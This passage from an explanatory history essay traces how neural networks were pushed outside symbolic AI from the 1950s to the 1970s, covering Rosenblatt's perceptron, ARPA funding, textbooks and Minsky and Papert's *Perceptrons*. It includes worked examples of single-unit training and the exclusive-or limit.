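# Why neural networks were excluded from artificial intelligence and later came to define it

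## What would it mean for a neural network not to be AI?

Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) uses neural networks. In the 1970s, most researchers who described their work as AI did not count neural networks as part of it. Yet the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name had listed "neuron nets" among its topics, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM.

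A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. In symbolic AI, the tradition that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s, programmers instead write explicit rules, and a computer applies them to symbols that stand for things in the world. Both traditions grew out of cybernetics, the study in the 1940s and 1950s of feedback and control in animals and machines. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that idealised nerve cells could carry out logical operations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), a survey for the Pentagon's research agency, dates the start of modern neural network research to their work.

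The name AI came later, and not everybody liked it. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, reproduces two accounts of the 1956 Dartmouth College summer school, where participants argued for cybernetics, automata studies, complex information processing and machine intelligence as alternatives. John McCarthy, who insisted on "artificial intelligence", had just co-edited a book titled *Automata Studies* and had received mostly mathematical papers that bored him. He wanted a name that set his subject apart from automata theory. Artzi, a computer scientist, half hoped to find something nefarious in the choice but found only "conventional academic marketing and territorial marking". Still, a name chosen to mark territory is a poor test of whether a method belongs to the field.

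### One unit and one rule

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. To explain training, MIT Lincoln Laboratory uses the example of a single neuron that has to turn on a light whenever two input voltages add up to more than 0.5. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the unit starts with weights of 1.3 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, and the inputs are 0.8 and −0.4. The weighted total is 1.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.84, which exceeds the threshold, so the light goes on. It should have stayed off, because the inputs add up to only 0.4. The trainer (in practice a few lines of code) subtracts half of each input from that input's weight and raises the threshold by 0.5. When the light stays off but should have been on, the trainer makes the opposite changes.

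| Trial | Inputs | Light should be | Weights | Threshold | Weighted total | Light is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.4 | off | 1.3, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | on (wrong) |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.6 | on | 0.9, 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.60 | off (wrong) |
| 3 | −0.3, 0.1 | off | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.20 | off (right) |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.3 | on | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | on (right) |

The correction after trial 1 overshoots, so the unit fails trial 2. The correction after trial 2 leaves it with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, and from then on it does what the trainer wanted. Two corrections are enough only because the numbers in this example fit together so well, and real training takes many more. On a graph with one input on each axis, the unit has learned the line where the inputs sum to 0.5, which separates the cases with the light on from the cases with the light off. With three inputs, the boundary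 would be a plane.

A symbolic programmer would do the same job with one rule: IF the first input plus the second input exceeds 0.5, THEN turn on the light. The two versions behave identically, but in the symbolic one a person knew the 0.5 and wrote it down, while in the neural one a procedure reached it by correcting mistakes on examples.

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory made neural networks famous by presenting a simulation of his trainable network, the perceptron, at a press event in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes the *New York Times* report, according to which the machine had to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right of its field and was correct 97 times in 100. Rosenblatt said it had needed only thirty to forty squares to learn the difference. A rule could do this task too (IF most of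 the square lies left of the middle line, THEN answer "left"). So could a single unit with a threshold of zero and weights set by hand, +1 for every point on the left of the image and −1 for every point on the right. Training is useful for other tasks, such as recognising speech or handwriting, because nobody knows how to write a good rule for them.

Symbolic systems become interesting when they apply many rules to many stored facts. From "Rex is a dog" and "IF x is a dog, THEN x is an animal", a program can infer that Rex is an animal, then use that conclusion in further inferences. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the revival of neural networks, contrasted symbols with neural networks in a 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He said a bare symbol can only be the same as another symbol or different from it. A modern network turns the word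 "cat" into a long list of numbers, and similar things have similar lists.

To make an expert system, a symbolic program that applies a human specialist's rules, a developer watches the specialist at work and writes out the rules. The developer of a neural network instead designs an arrangement of units and supplies examples. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton even called trained networks "not computer programs at all". People write the program that governs the learning, but the structure in the finished system comes from the data.

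None of this makes learning better in general. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) discusses a small network that needed 2,232 rounds of training to tell whether two binary digits were different, which is trivial to program. Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician and well-known critic of neural networks, asked whether one should be more impressed that the network learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. It was reasonable to be unsure of the answer in 1988.

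### What "not AI" can mean

Someone who says a neural network is not AI may mean that its researchers don't call it AI because they think they are doing something else, that editors, conference organisers and funders exclude the work whatever its researchers call it, or that the method can never lead to intelligence. Only the last claim is about what the machines can do, and a person can hold any one of the three without the others.

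Hinton, a champion of neural networks, objected to calling them AI, but he did not mean this as a criticism of them. In an interview that the University of Edinburgh (2024) recorded for a history of AI there, he recalled that in the 1970s, and to some extent in the 1980s, "AI meant symbolic AI", and that neural nets were the opposing approach. When neural networks started to work and people started calling them AI, he was irritated and tried to get people to "say it wasn't AI it was something different". "That was hopeless," he added, because politicians, funders and industry wanted the name.

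He was also remembering events from decades earlier, and he had gone to Edinburgh in 1972 as a graduate student in AI, which complicates his account. But documents from the 1980s support what he said about usage. In a foreword dated June 1988 to the DARPA survey, the agency's Jasper Lupo named two mature advances in computing, numerical processing and "knowledge processing (artificial intelligence)", and presented neural networks as the next. Elsewhere in the survey, MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that some people saw neural networks as an alternative to AI, a way to attack problems that AI had failed to solve.

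Usage varied, though. In the same year that a sponsor of neural networks placed them outside AI, Papert, one of their best-known critics, called connectionism (the research tradition built on them) "one trend in AI".

The evidence that institutions left neural networks out is stronger, because it does not depend on anyone's memory. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that the field's scope "had been redefined to exclude connectionism", citing textbooks of the 1980s that no longer covered the subject. Olazaran adds the main anthology of 1963, whose editors admitted to a "bias", and the international AI conference of 1973, whose organisers decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, a neighbouring subject. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) says that the symbolic school "mocked and ostracized" neural network research for a long time. It also maps the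 hundred most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". The map splits into two communities, one with McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, and the other with Hinton. This is good evidence of a divide but weaker evidence of an expulsion, since the map pools publications from every period up to early 2018 and includes the neural network authors.

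Some researchers outside AI had never been part of it. Haigh reports the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek's finding that many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, often in engineering schools, saw their field as pattern recognition or machine learning (the study of programs that improve from data) rather than AI.

At Edinburgh, Hinton heard daily that neural networks could not lead to intelligence. The other students and some of the staff told him that neural networks were no good because they could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself partway through and then picks up where it left off. Everybody there programmed in a language built around recursion and, according to Hinton, considered it the essence of intelligence.

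Hinton answered by building a neural network that could do recursion. It drew capital letters, and it defined an I as a T with an extra stroke across the bottom. To draw an I, it had to put the I aside, draw a T with the same units and weights, and then return to the I. It recovered the I using a short-term memory that linked the states of different groups of units. Hinton presented this in 1973, in his first talk to the research group, and he doubts that anyone understood it. He remembers being told that anyone who wants recursion should just use a computer.

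This account comes from Hinton alone, and he later won the argument, so it should be treated with some caution. It does show that the objection was about what any intelligent system must be able to do and had little to do with terminology. Newell was an exception. According to Hinton, Newell thought neural nets were nonsense but was not certain of it, and he considered it good for Carnegie Mellon, a leading centre of AI, to have one person working on them.

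"Not really AI" sums up these separate exclusions. No single body ever issued an official ruling to that effect.

### Boundary-work

Disputes of this kind involve what sociologists call boundary-work, in which scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart from a rival activity. Gieryn (1983) described it in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, which examined how scientists draw the line in practice, when jobs, money and prestige depend on it. Philosophers had long looked instead for the property that separates science from everything else. According to Gieryn, scientists do boundary-work to extend their authority into areas that other professions claim, to keep authority and resources for themselves by defining rivals as outsiders, or to protect their autonomy by blaming others for bad consequences.

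His Victorian example is the physicist John Tyndall, who needed to distinguish science from both religion and engineering. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as abstract and pure when he contrasted it with engineering, because the engineers' steam engines were plainly useful too. Science is all of these things, so Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith. Symbolic AI and neural networks likewise really are different methods, as the light example shows, so a person who drew a line between them did not have to invent a difference.

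Keeping resources from rivals is the purpose that fits neural networks best, and Papert, who took part in the dispute, half admits it. He retells the history as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for the fortune of "Lord DARPA", and he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. He concedes that there was "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of simple networks, and that part of the drive came from seeing funding go to misleading applications, but he insists that most of the motive lay elsewhere. Half a century later, funding favors neural networks. Hinton complained in the University of Edinburgh interview that governments now fund AI, meaning neural networks, and that symbolic researchers ask for a share because they do AI too. Protecting autonomy has no obvious counterpart in this dispute.

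Two cautions apply. Gieryn's three cases all set science against something outside it, and he only remarks that the same style is "no doubt useful" between specialties or theoretical orientations within science. Applying it to AI is an extension that he expected and did not test. Also, showing that people did boundary-work does not show that they were wrong. Another of his cases is phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull. Edinburgh's anatomists kept its advocates out of the university and the learned societies partly to protect their own position, and phrenology was still false. Whether the critics of neural networks had good technical grounds is a separate matter, and the term leaves it open. (The AI effect, the habit of withdrawing the name from a method once it works, is something else again. Neural networks lost the name at a time when they did not work very well.)

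The boundary of AI has since moved so far that people now apply the new one to the past. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes a January 2026 *Financial Times* article on the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, which refers to "AI research — or neural networks, as the technology was then called" in the 1980s as practically a dead field. Neural networks were marginal for part of that decade, but AI was booming because of expert systems and public funding.

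### Timeline

- 1943: McCulloch and Pitts show that idealised neurons can carry out logical operations.
- 1955: McCarthy and three colleagues propose the Dartmouth summer school on "artificial intelligence" and list "neuron nets" among its topics.
- 1958: Rosenblatt demonstrates the perceptron in Washington.
- 1969: Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*.
- 1973: The organisers of the international AI conference decide not to accept papers on pattern recognition.
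- 1986: David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams publish an article in *Nature* on backpropagation, a method for training networks of several layers.
- 2012: A network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points.
- 2024: Hinton shares the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

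## How did neural networks end up outside the field by the 1970s?

Neural networks started out inside the field. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund about ten people to study artificial intelligence for two months. The third of its seven topics, "Neuron Nets", was how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. The proposal named nine people who had worked on this, and said that the results so far were partial and that the problem needed more theory.

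Two of the nine, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, were also proposers. Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets and had written a Princeton thesis called "Neural Nets and the Brain Model Problem". Rochester, of IBM, had simulated nets on a computer. A third proposer, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, wanted to design brain models that would adapt to gradually harder environments. Only McCarthy planned something quite different, an artificial language in which a machine could make conjectures and refer to itself.

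The individual plans also contain doubts about networks, some from people who had tried them. Minsky thought it easy to design a machine that learns by trial and error which output to give for each input. But he wrote that unless it could form abstractions, it would move through a complicated environment only by "painfully slow steps". He wanted the machine to build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there first. Rochester had used simulated nets to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts, revised the theory after the first experiments, and was running a second set. He reported that too many links between neurons and problem solving were unknown "for this approach to work quite yet", and planned to write a program for a limited class of problems next. McCarthy doubted that trial and error would produce complicated behaviour if a machine applied it directly to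 its senses and movements.

### Whom McCarthy wanted to avoid

Cardon and colleagues, citing the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, instead write that McCarthy and Minsky coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 to oppose the connectionism of early cybernetics. If that were right, the name would have excluded neural networks from the start.

The most direct evidence that Cardon and colleagues give is a remark McCarthy made three decades later. Reviewing *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by sociologists and philosophers, McCarthy (1988) wrote that one of his reasons for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, and he did not want to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or have to argue with him. Cardon and colleagues print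 a reworded version that leaves out the word "analog". An analog machine represents quantities by continuously varying voltages, whereas Rochester ran his neuron nets on a digital computer, so McCarthy's complaint about analog feedback did not apply to them.

Other details in the same review also count against the claim. McCarthy reports that Minsky denied any influence from Wiener or John von Neumann but did mention Nicolas Rashevsky, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, all theorists of nerve nets. The proposal survives with a mailing list of 47 people interested in "the artificial intelligence problem". The list includes McCulloch, the British cyberneticians Ross Ashby and Donald MacKay, and Julian Bigelow, who had written one of the founding papers of cybernetics with Wiener in 1943. Wiener is missing, which fits McCarthy's story, though there may have been other reasons. The proposal defines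 the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, which leaves the method open.

The documents support a narrower claim than the one Cardon and colleagues make. McCarthy wanted to get away from Wiener and analog feedback, but the name "artificial intelligence" covered neural networks when he introduced it in 1955. Cardon and colleagues' reading does have some support. McCarthy grouped McCulloch with Wiener and von Neumann when he said that his own approach and those of Minsky, Newell and Simon were quite different. He also recalled that the Dartmouth meeting gave the first public emphasis to the idea that the key to AI was programming computers rather than building machines, and people who believed this had less reason to wire up artificial neurons. But a network can also be a program, as Rochester's was, and Rosenblatt did not describe the perceptron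 until 1957, so nobody could have chosen the name to exclude him. Even Cardon and colleagues note that researchers still saw networks as a possible path to AI in the early 1960s.

### Rosenblatt's own view

Frank Rosenblatt, the most famous neural network researcher of the period, was a psychologist by training and did not want to describe his aims as artificial intelligence. His project began as internal research at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo under the name PARA, for "Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton". By his account in the laboratory's *Research Trends*, it won the support of the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in July 1957. A second programme followed at Cornell University in Ithaca in 1959.

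In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) gave three reasons for the hostility to his work. The early reports had lacked mathematical rigour, newspapers had covered the work badly (he cites the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", from Tulsa, Oklahoma), and, "perhaps most significant", people had misunderstood his motives. He wanted to find the principles behind natural intelligence, and a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model". His programme was "not primarily concerned with the invention of devices" for "artificial intelligence" (the quotation marks around the term are his), though inventors of such devices were welcome to use his results.

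Rosenblatt had earlier made bolder claims. In 1959 he called the perceptron the first machine capable of original ideas, and in 1960, in an answer reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin's *Perceptron* (2025), he said that his group was interested in duplicating human learning, if that was possible. A machine that duplicated human learning would surely have met the definition on the Dartmouth mailing list. Rosenblatt declined AI as a goal but made claims about abilities that belonged to it, which helps explain why people in AI treated him as a competitor.

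Rosenblatt's 1962 book makes it harder to divide the period neatly into neural and symbolic camps. In it he split brain modellers into two groups, monotypic and genotypic. Monotypic modellers decide exactly what a machine should compute and then design a circuit for it. Genotypic modellers, himself included, set rules for generating a whole class of networks, leave the individual connections to chance, and then study what the networks have in common. Olazaran, whose 1991 thesis is the fullest account of the dispute, takes "monotypic" to mean symbol-processing. But Rosenblatt's main examples are the logical nets of McCulloch and Pitts and their successors, so much of his disagreement was with other network designers. He complained that a single wrong connection could stop some of their machines from working. He and Minsky had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and Rosenblatt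 (1958) had listed Minsky among the theorists of such nets. By 1962 he counted Minsky among those who shared his preference for a probabilistic approach, but also called him a member of the "loyal opposition".

Some opponents objected even to displaying Rosenblatt's perceptron beside a computer. Leon Harmon, a computer engineer whose name is on the Dartmouth mailing list, was still angry years later that the Smithsonian had given a perceptron floor space next to von Neumann's computer. Lehigh University's exhibition page *Principles of Neurodynamics* now describes the Smithsonian's perceptron as the first dedicated AI computer.

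### How the field narrowed

Rosenblatt's wishes explain at most his own position. The editors, funders and teachers who left networks out had their own reasons, which changed over time.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, described "neural cybernetics" as an opposing school that tried to design intelligent machines by connecting large numbers of very simple elements. They thought intelligent performance was hard enough to achieve without starting from scratch, and preferred programs into which people had built as much complexity as they understood. They chose papers by how far the work had advanced towards AI, and left out the neural approach because they judged its progress "barely discernible". They still saw networks as an attempt at the same goal, and they did include two papers on pattern recognition.

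In his 1968 collection *Semantic Information Processing*, Minsky asked why symbolic programs solved much harder problems than self-organizing systems, the category that included neural networks. He answered that programmers gave symbolic programs suitable methods and specific facts, so the programs did not have to evolve everything from an unstructured start. He and his colleagues had therefore agreed to "set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge" until they better understood how to represent and use it. This was a reasonable order of work, and Minsky presented it as a postponement. But learning, which the Dartmouth proposal had included in its founding conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning", was the chief attraction of neural networks, so a field that postponed it had little use for them.

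Funding then concentrated the field in a few places. The sociologist James Fleck estimated that ARPA, the Pentagon agency that later became DARPA, supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Cardon and colleagues present this figure as the share of ARPA and Air Force money that the leading symbolic group received, which is a different quantity. According to Fleck, ARPA preferred a few centres, and the cost of computers effectively kept other groups from competing. The main centres were MIT (Minsky), Carnegie (Newell and Simon) and Stanford (McCarthy).

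Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who sat on an Air Force advisory board, argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the science they needed. ARPA offered to set up an office and a budget for that science if Licklider would run it, and he counted AI as relevant. ARPA consulted the scientific establishment little, if at all. McCarthy thought this was lucky for AI, which he believed would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists and psychologists. The arrangement lasted into the 1970s. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, acknowledged ARPA's sponsorship of their laboratory through an ONR contract. At Stanford, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1971), in *Project Technical Report*, reused most of the text of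 their proposal to ARPA for the following two fiscal years.

Rosenblatt had no comparable funding. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that the office could give $40,000 or $50,000 where ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Denicoff said Rosenblatt failed to get money from ARPA or the National Science Foundation because he offered science without a large practical payoff. Marshall Yovits, who had run the perceptron's funding at ONR, added that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War.

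The size of Rosenblatt's grants is uncertain. Richard O'Brien, who headed biological sciences at Cornell, said after his death that Rosenblatt had once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which "melted like summer snow". O'Brien blamed the Mansfield amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited its research money to work of direct military relevance. But Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt was already unable to attract more money well before 1969. Both may be right, since O'Brien could have been counting grants for Rosenblatt's other projects, which included experiments on memory transfer in rats. If Denicoff is right, though, the amendment came too late to explain why the large perceptron project never got going.

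The evidence that the 1973 conference excluded pattern recognition is thin. Olazaran reports it in a footnote that cites one page of a 1978 study by Fleck, and he adds that the subject had been declining within symbolic AI for much longer. Even if Fleck described the decision correctly, pattern recognition also included statistical methods unrelated to neurons. The episode is better treated as a sign of which way the field was moving than as a ban on neural networks.

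By 1976 Newell and Simon had a theory that intelligence required symbols. Their physical symbol system hypothesis was that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is, roughly, a machine that stores symbols in structures and runs processes that create and change those structures. The hypothesis implies that any such system can become generally intelligent if it is large enough and properly organized, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon also hypothesized that these systems solve problems by search, producing and modifying symbol structures until one of them is a solution.

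The word "necessary" excludes neural networks only indirectly. If someone had built a neural network with general intelligence, Newell and Simon would have predicted that its units, taken together, were carrying out operations on symbols, much as transistors do in a computer. The network would then have been another way of building a symbol system. Their claim was empirical, because a generally intelligent network in which analysis found no symbols would have refuted it. The weak point is their evidence. Alongside the successes of symbolic programs, they cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligent activity might come about, but by then almost nobody was receiving money to develop one.

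Textbooks passed this view on to students. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks that appeared between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had been Minsky's doctoral students. The most widely adopted, by Patrick Winston of MIT, appeared in 1977 and never mentioned connectionist approaches, although Winston specialized in learning and vision, where neural networks now dominate. Elaine Rich's 1983 book, which became its main rival, gave them two sentences. She wrote that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from a random network but "none of them have met with any degree of success", so she would not discuss the approach further.

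Rich gives the same reason that Feigenbaum and Feldman gave in 1963, a judgement about results. But Feigenbaum and Feldman had described the school they were leaving out, while a student who learned AI from Winston in 1977 would not have known it existed.

### Where the researchers went

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University moved into signal processing. In 1959 Widrow and Marcian Hoff had found a rule, known as LMS, for correcting the weights of a single artificial neuron. It worked very well for tasks that nobody thought of as intelligent. Widrow's group used it to build antennas that automatically became less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. At Bell Laboratories, R. W. Lucky's team corrected the distortion of telephone lines with adaptive filters, which did better than fixed ones because every line is different. Others there built a device that cancelled echoes on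 long-distance calls. Widrow told Olazaran that even the cheapest modems came to contain a chip that ran LMS, in effect "a neural net with one neuron". The method was widely used in commercial products while AI textbooks ignored it.

At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen, Nils Nilsson and their colleagues had been building a neural network machine called Minos. Around 1965 or 1966, with money running out, they moved into symbolic AI with Shakey, a robot that reasoned with symbols. They had to hire Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, which shows how far apart the two communities already were. Nilsson told Olazaran that he still expected neural networks to be useful some day, but that his group had gone about as far as it could with them.

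Some of these converts then helped write the textbooks. Nilsson's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980) was the first serious competitor to Winston's book, and Communications of the ACM classes the major textbooks of that time as entirely symbolic. Two other veterans of the SRI group, Richard Duda and Peter Hart, published a book on pattern recognition and scene analysis in 1973. Haigh includes it among his seven AI textbooks, which suggests that pattern recognition had not left AI completely, despite the conference organisers' decision that year.

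Others continued in psychology, neurobiology and mathematics, often far from the main AI laboratories. In the United States they included Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson, Michael Arbib and Leon Cooper. Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw and Hinton worked in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked in Japan. Olazaran judges that such research stayed relatively strong in Europe, though Europeans focused more on brains than on machines. When the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, he made computer-based research on the nervous system one of his three main divisions. His survey therefore still covered this kind of work, which Winston's textbook left out four years later.

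Rosenblatt continued his research. His last machine, Tobermory, was named after a talking cat in a short story by Saki and filled a large room at Cornell. It was meant to see, hear and speak, so that it could, for example, report that a mouse had run across the room and give its reasons for saying so. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday.

### Was AI in a winter?

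Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that AI's research community grew steadily through the 1970s, although the field had prominent critics from the late 1960s onward. Popular histories often describe that decade as the first "AI winter", when money and interest dried up, but Haigh places the real winter after the boom of the 1980s. If he is right, a general collapse of AI does not explain why neural networks ended up outside the field.

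Part of his evidence comes from teaching. The model curriculum that the ACM, the American computing society, published in 1968 had 22 courses, including an AI elective for master's students and a few undergraduates. The course description expressed doubt that AI had much theory to teach and suggested surveying cases. The 1978 curriculum had an AI elective with a definite list of topics and recommended LISP in a core course. In the meantime, textbooks replaced anthologies, and the number of computer science bachelor's degrees awarded in the United States each year rose from 2,388 to 15,121.

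These figures measure students and books, and they are compatible with bad years for grants. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that Lighthill wrote his survey to help the Science Research Council decide on funding requests, and elsewhere McCarthy blamed it for one of the "dry periods" in British funding. In America, ARPA's budget stopped growing towards the end of the 1960s, and its money for SRI's robot project later ran out. So whether there was a winter depends partly on the country and on whether one counts people or grants.

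The dispute matters less for neural networks than it seems to, because Widrow's group and the SRI group had both given them up by about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* and seven before Lighthill's report. When the field dropped networks, it was young, expanding, and better funded than ever before.

### Results or power?

Olazaran explains the exclusion of neural networks as the result of a controversy over the perceptron that one side closed, an explanation that does not depend on an AI winter. Minsky and Papert's theorems applied to single-layer machines, but people took them as a judgment against neural networks in general. Olazaran sees nothing logical or natural in that conclusion and argues that it won acceptance because the critics had strong allies. Symbolic AI had ARPA's support and a growing list of programs, and it suited the digital computer, while Rosenblatt was isolated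 in his laboratory. The judgment then helped symbolic AI, because a field with no credible rival is easier to fund. Newell later judged that symbolic AI had finished emerging by 1965, but he could find no event to mark the date. Olazaran suggests that the crisis of neural networks was that event.

One explanation is that neural networks had serious technical problems, which their own supporters acknowledged. The worst was that the early machines judged how similar two shapes were by how many sensors they shared. On a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors, the size used in Rosenblatt's Mark I, a square covering 5 by 5 sensors on the left shares none with an identical square on the right. A triangle of 15 sensors drawn inside the first square shares all 15 with it. The machine would therefore treat the triangle as much more similar to the first square than the second square is. It could learn to tell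 left from right, as in the 1958 demonstration, but it had no general concept of a square. Rosenblatt openly admitted this. In 1962 he published a list of fifteen problems for future work and picked out two as the most baffling, telling a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations.

More layers might have helped, but nobody knew how to train them properly. In Widrow's Madaline, for example, several trainable units each cast a vote, and a fixed rule combined the votes. Suppose that three units vote no, no and yes, that the majority decides, and that the right answer is yes. One "no" vote has to change, so the trainer corrects whichever of those two units needs the smaller adjustment. This works because the trainer knows how the votes are combined. If the machine must also learn how much weight to give each vote, a wrong answer may come from a bad vote or from too much weight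 on it, and Widrow had no general rule for deciding how much to correct each. His group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Rosen called this the most critical problem that his own group had failed to solve. Rosenblatt's book has a section headed "Back-Propagating Error Correction Procedures", a phrase that later became famous for a different and much better method, but the book still lists the training of the lower connections among the problems to be solved.

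The dates and the testimony both count against a purely social explanation. These researchers had no motive to flatter Minsky, and they stopped before he and Papert published. Widrow dismissed most of the theorems as irrelevant to the machines he had been building, and he had successful work on antennas to move to. Denicoff also doubted that more money would have saved Rosenblatt's research, and said he had often heard scientists ask for one more year and one more million dollars. Whether faster computers would have saved it is a different question. Olazaran reports all this, much of it from his own interviews, but he goes too far in treating the inference from the limits of single-layer machines to the limits of all networks as merely social. The inference was not a proof, as Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block pointed out in a 1970 review of *Perceptrons*, but it was reasonable to bet on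 something else after three capable groups had worked on the same problem for years without solving it.

The technical problems of neural networks cannot explain why symbolic AI's own problems had such different consequences. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, an MIT program of 1971, answered questions in English about a simulated table of blocks, and textbooks featured it for decades. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program was never robust, even within its tiny world. Rosenblatt is usually accused of overselling his machine, but symbolic AI was oversold too. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed a prediction, attributed to Minsky, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it. Rosen thought the article contained a lot of rubbish, but he was pleased with the publicity it brought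 his robot.

Symbolic researchers could survive a disappointing program because they had laboratories, students and a sponsor for the next one. Among network researchers, only one of the three main groups in the United States remained by 1966. So the technical failures are enough to explain why Widrow and Nilsson stopped, but Olazaran's account is needed to explain why hardly anyone in the main AI centres then took up the problem they had left.

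## What did Minsky and Papert's book prove about neural networks?

Minsky wrote *Perceptrons* with Papert, a South African who came to MIT in 1963 after several years with the child psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva. Both already had strong intuitions about what Rosenblatt's machines could not do. Papert recalled that it sometimes took years to prove an intuition or find out that it was wrong.

Minsky and Papert subtitled the book "An Introduction to Computational Geometry", and neural networks were only part of their interest. They wanted a theory of parallel computation, that is, of what a machine can compute when many small parts work at the same time without exchanging results. The perceptron was the simplest such machine that did something nontrivial.

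*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes a machine with two stages. Its input is a picture on a grid of points, each black or white. In the first stage, many small detectors each compute one yes-or-no fact about the picture, such as whether two particular points are both black. In the second stage, a single threshold unit, like the one in the light example, combines the results into one yes-or-no answer. Training changes only the weights and threshold of that unit, not the detectors, which are designed by hand or chosen at random.

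### Exclusive-or

The book's most famous limit was not a discovery of Minsky and Papert's, and it applies to the last unit only when nothing useful comes before it. Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs that should give 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit receives the inputs directly, with weights w1 and w2, and fires when the weighted total exceeds a threshold θ. Each of the four possible cases then puts a condition on the numbers:

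- Both inputs are 0. The total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Only the first input is 1. The unit must fire, so w1 > θ.
- Only the second input is 1. The unit must fire, so w2 > θ.
- Both inputs are 1. The unit must stay off, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding w1 > θ to w2 > θ gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No training procedure can find weights that work, because none exist. On a graph, the four cases are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

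A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. The share falls as inputs are added, to 104 of the 256 functions of three inputs and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four, which is under 3 per cent. J. K. Hawkins, an engineer, pointed out this decline in a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes. He used exclusive-or as his example, eight years before *Perceptrons*, and added that networks with more layers could compute any such function.

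A network can compute exclusive-or with two units between its inputs and its output, which researchers now call hidden units. Unit A has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, so it fires if at least one input is 1. Unit B has the same weights and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only if both inputs are 1. The output unit has a weight of +1 for A, a weight of −1 for B and a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Output unit's total | Output |
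|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A person can set these numbers by hand in a few minutes, but in 1969 nobody had a good general procedure for finding such numbers from examples.

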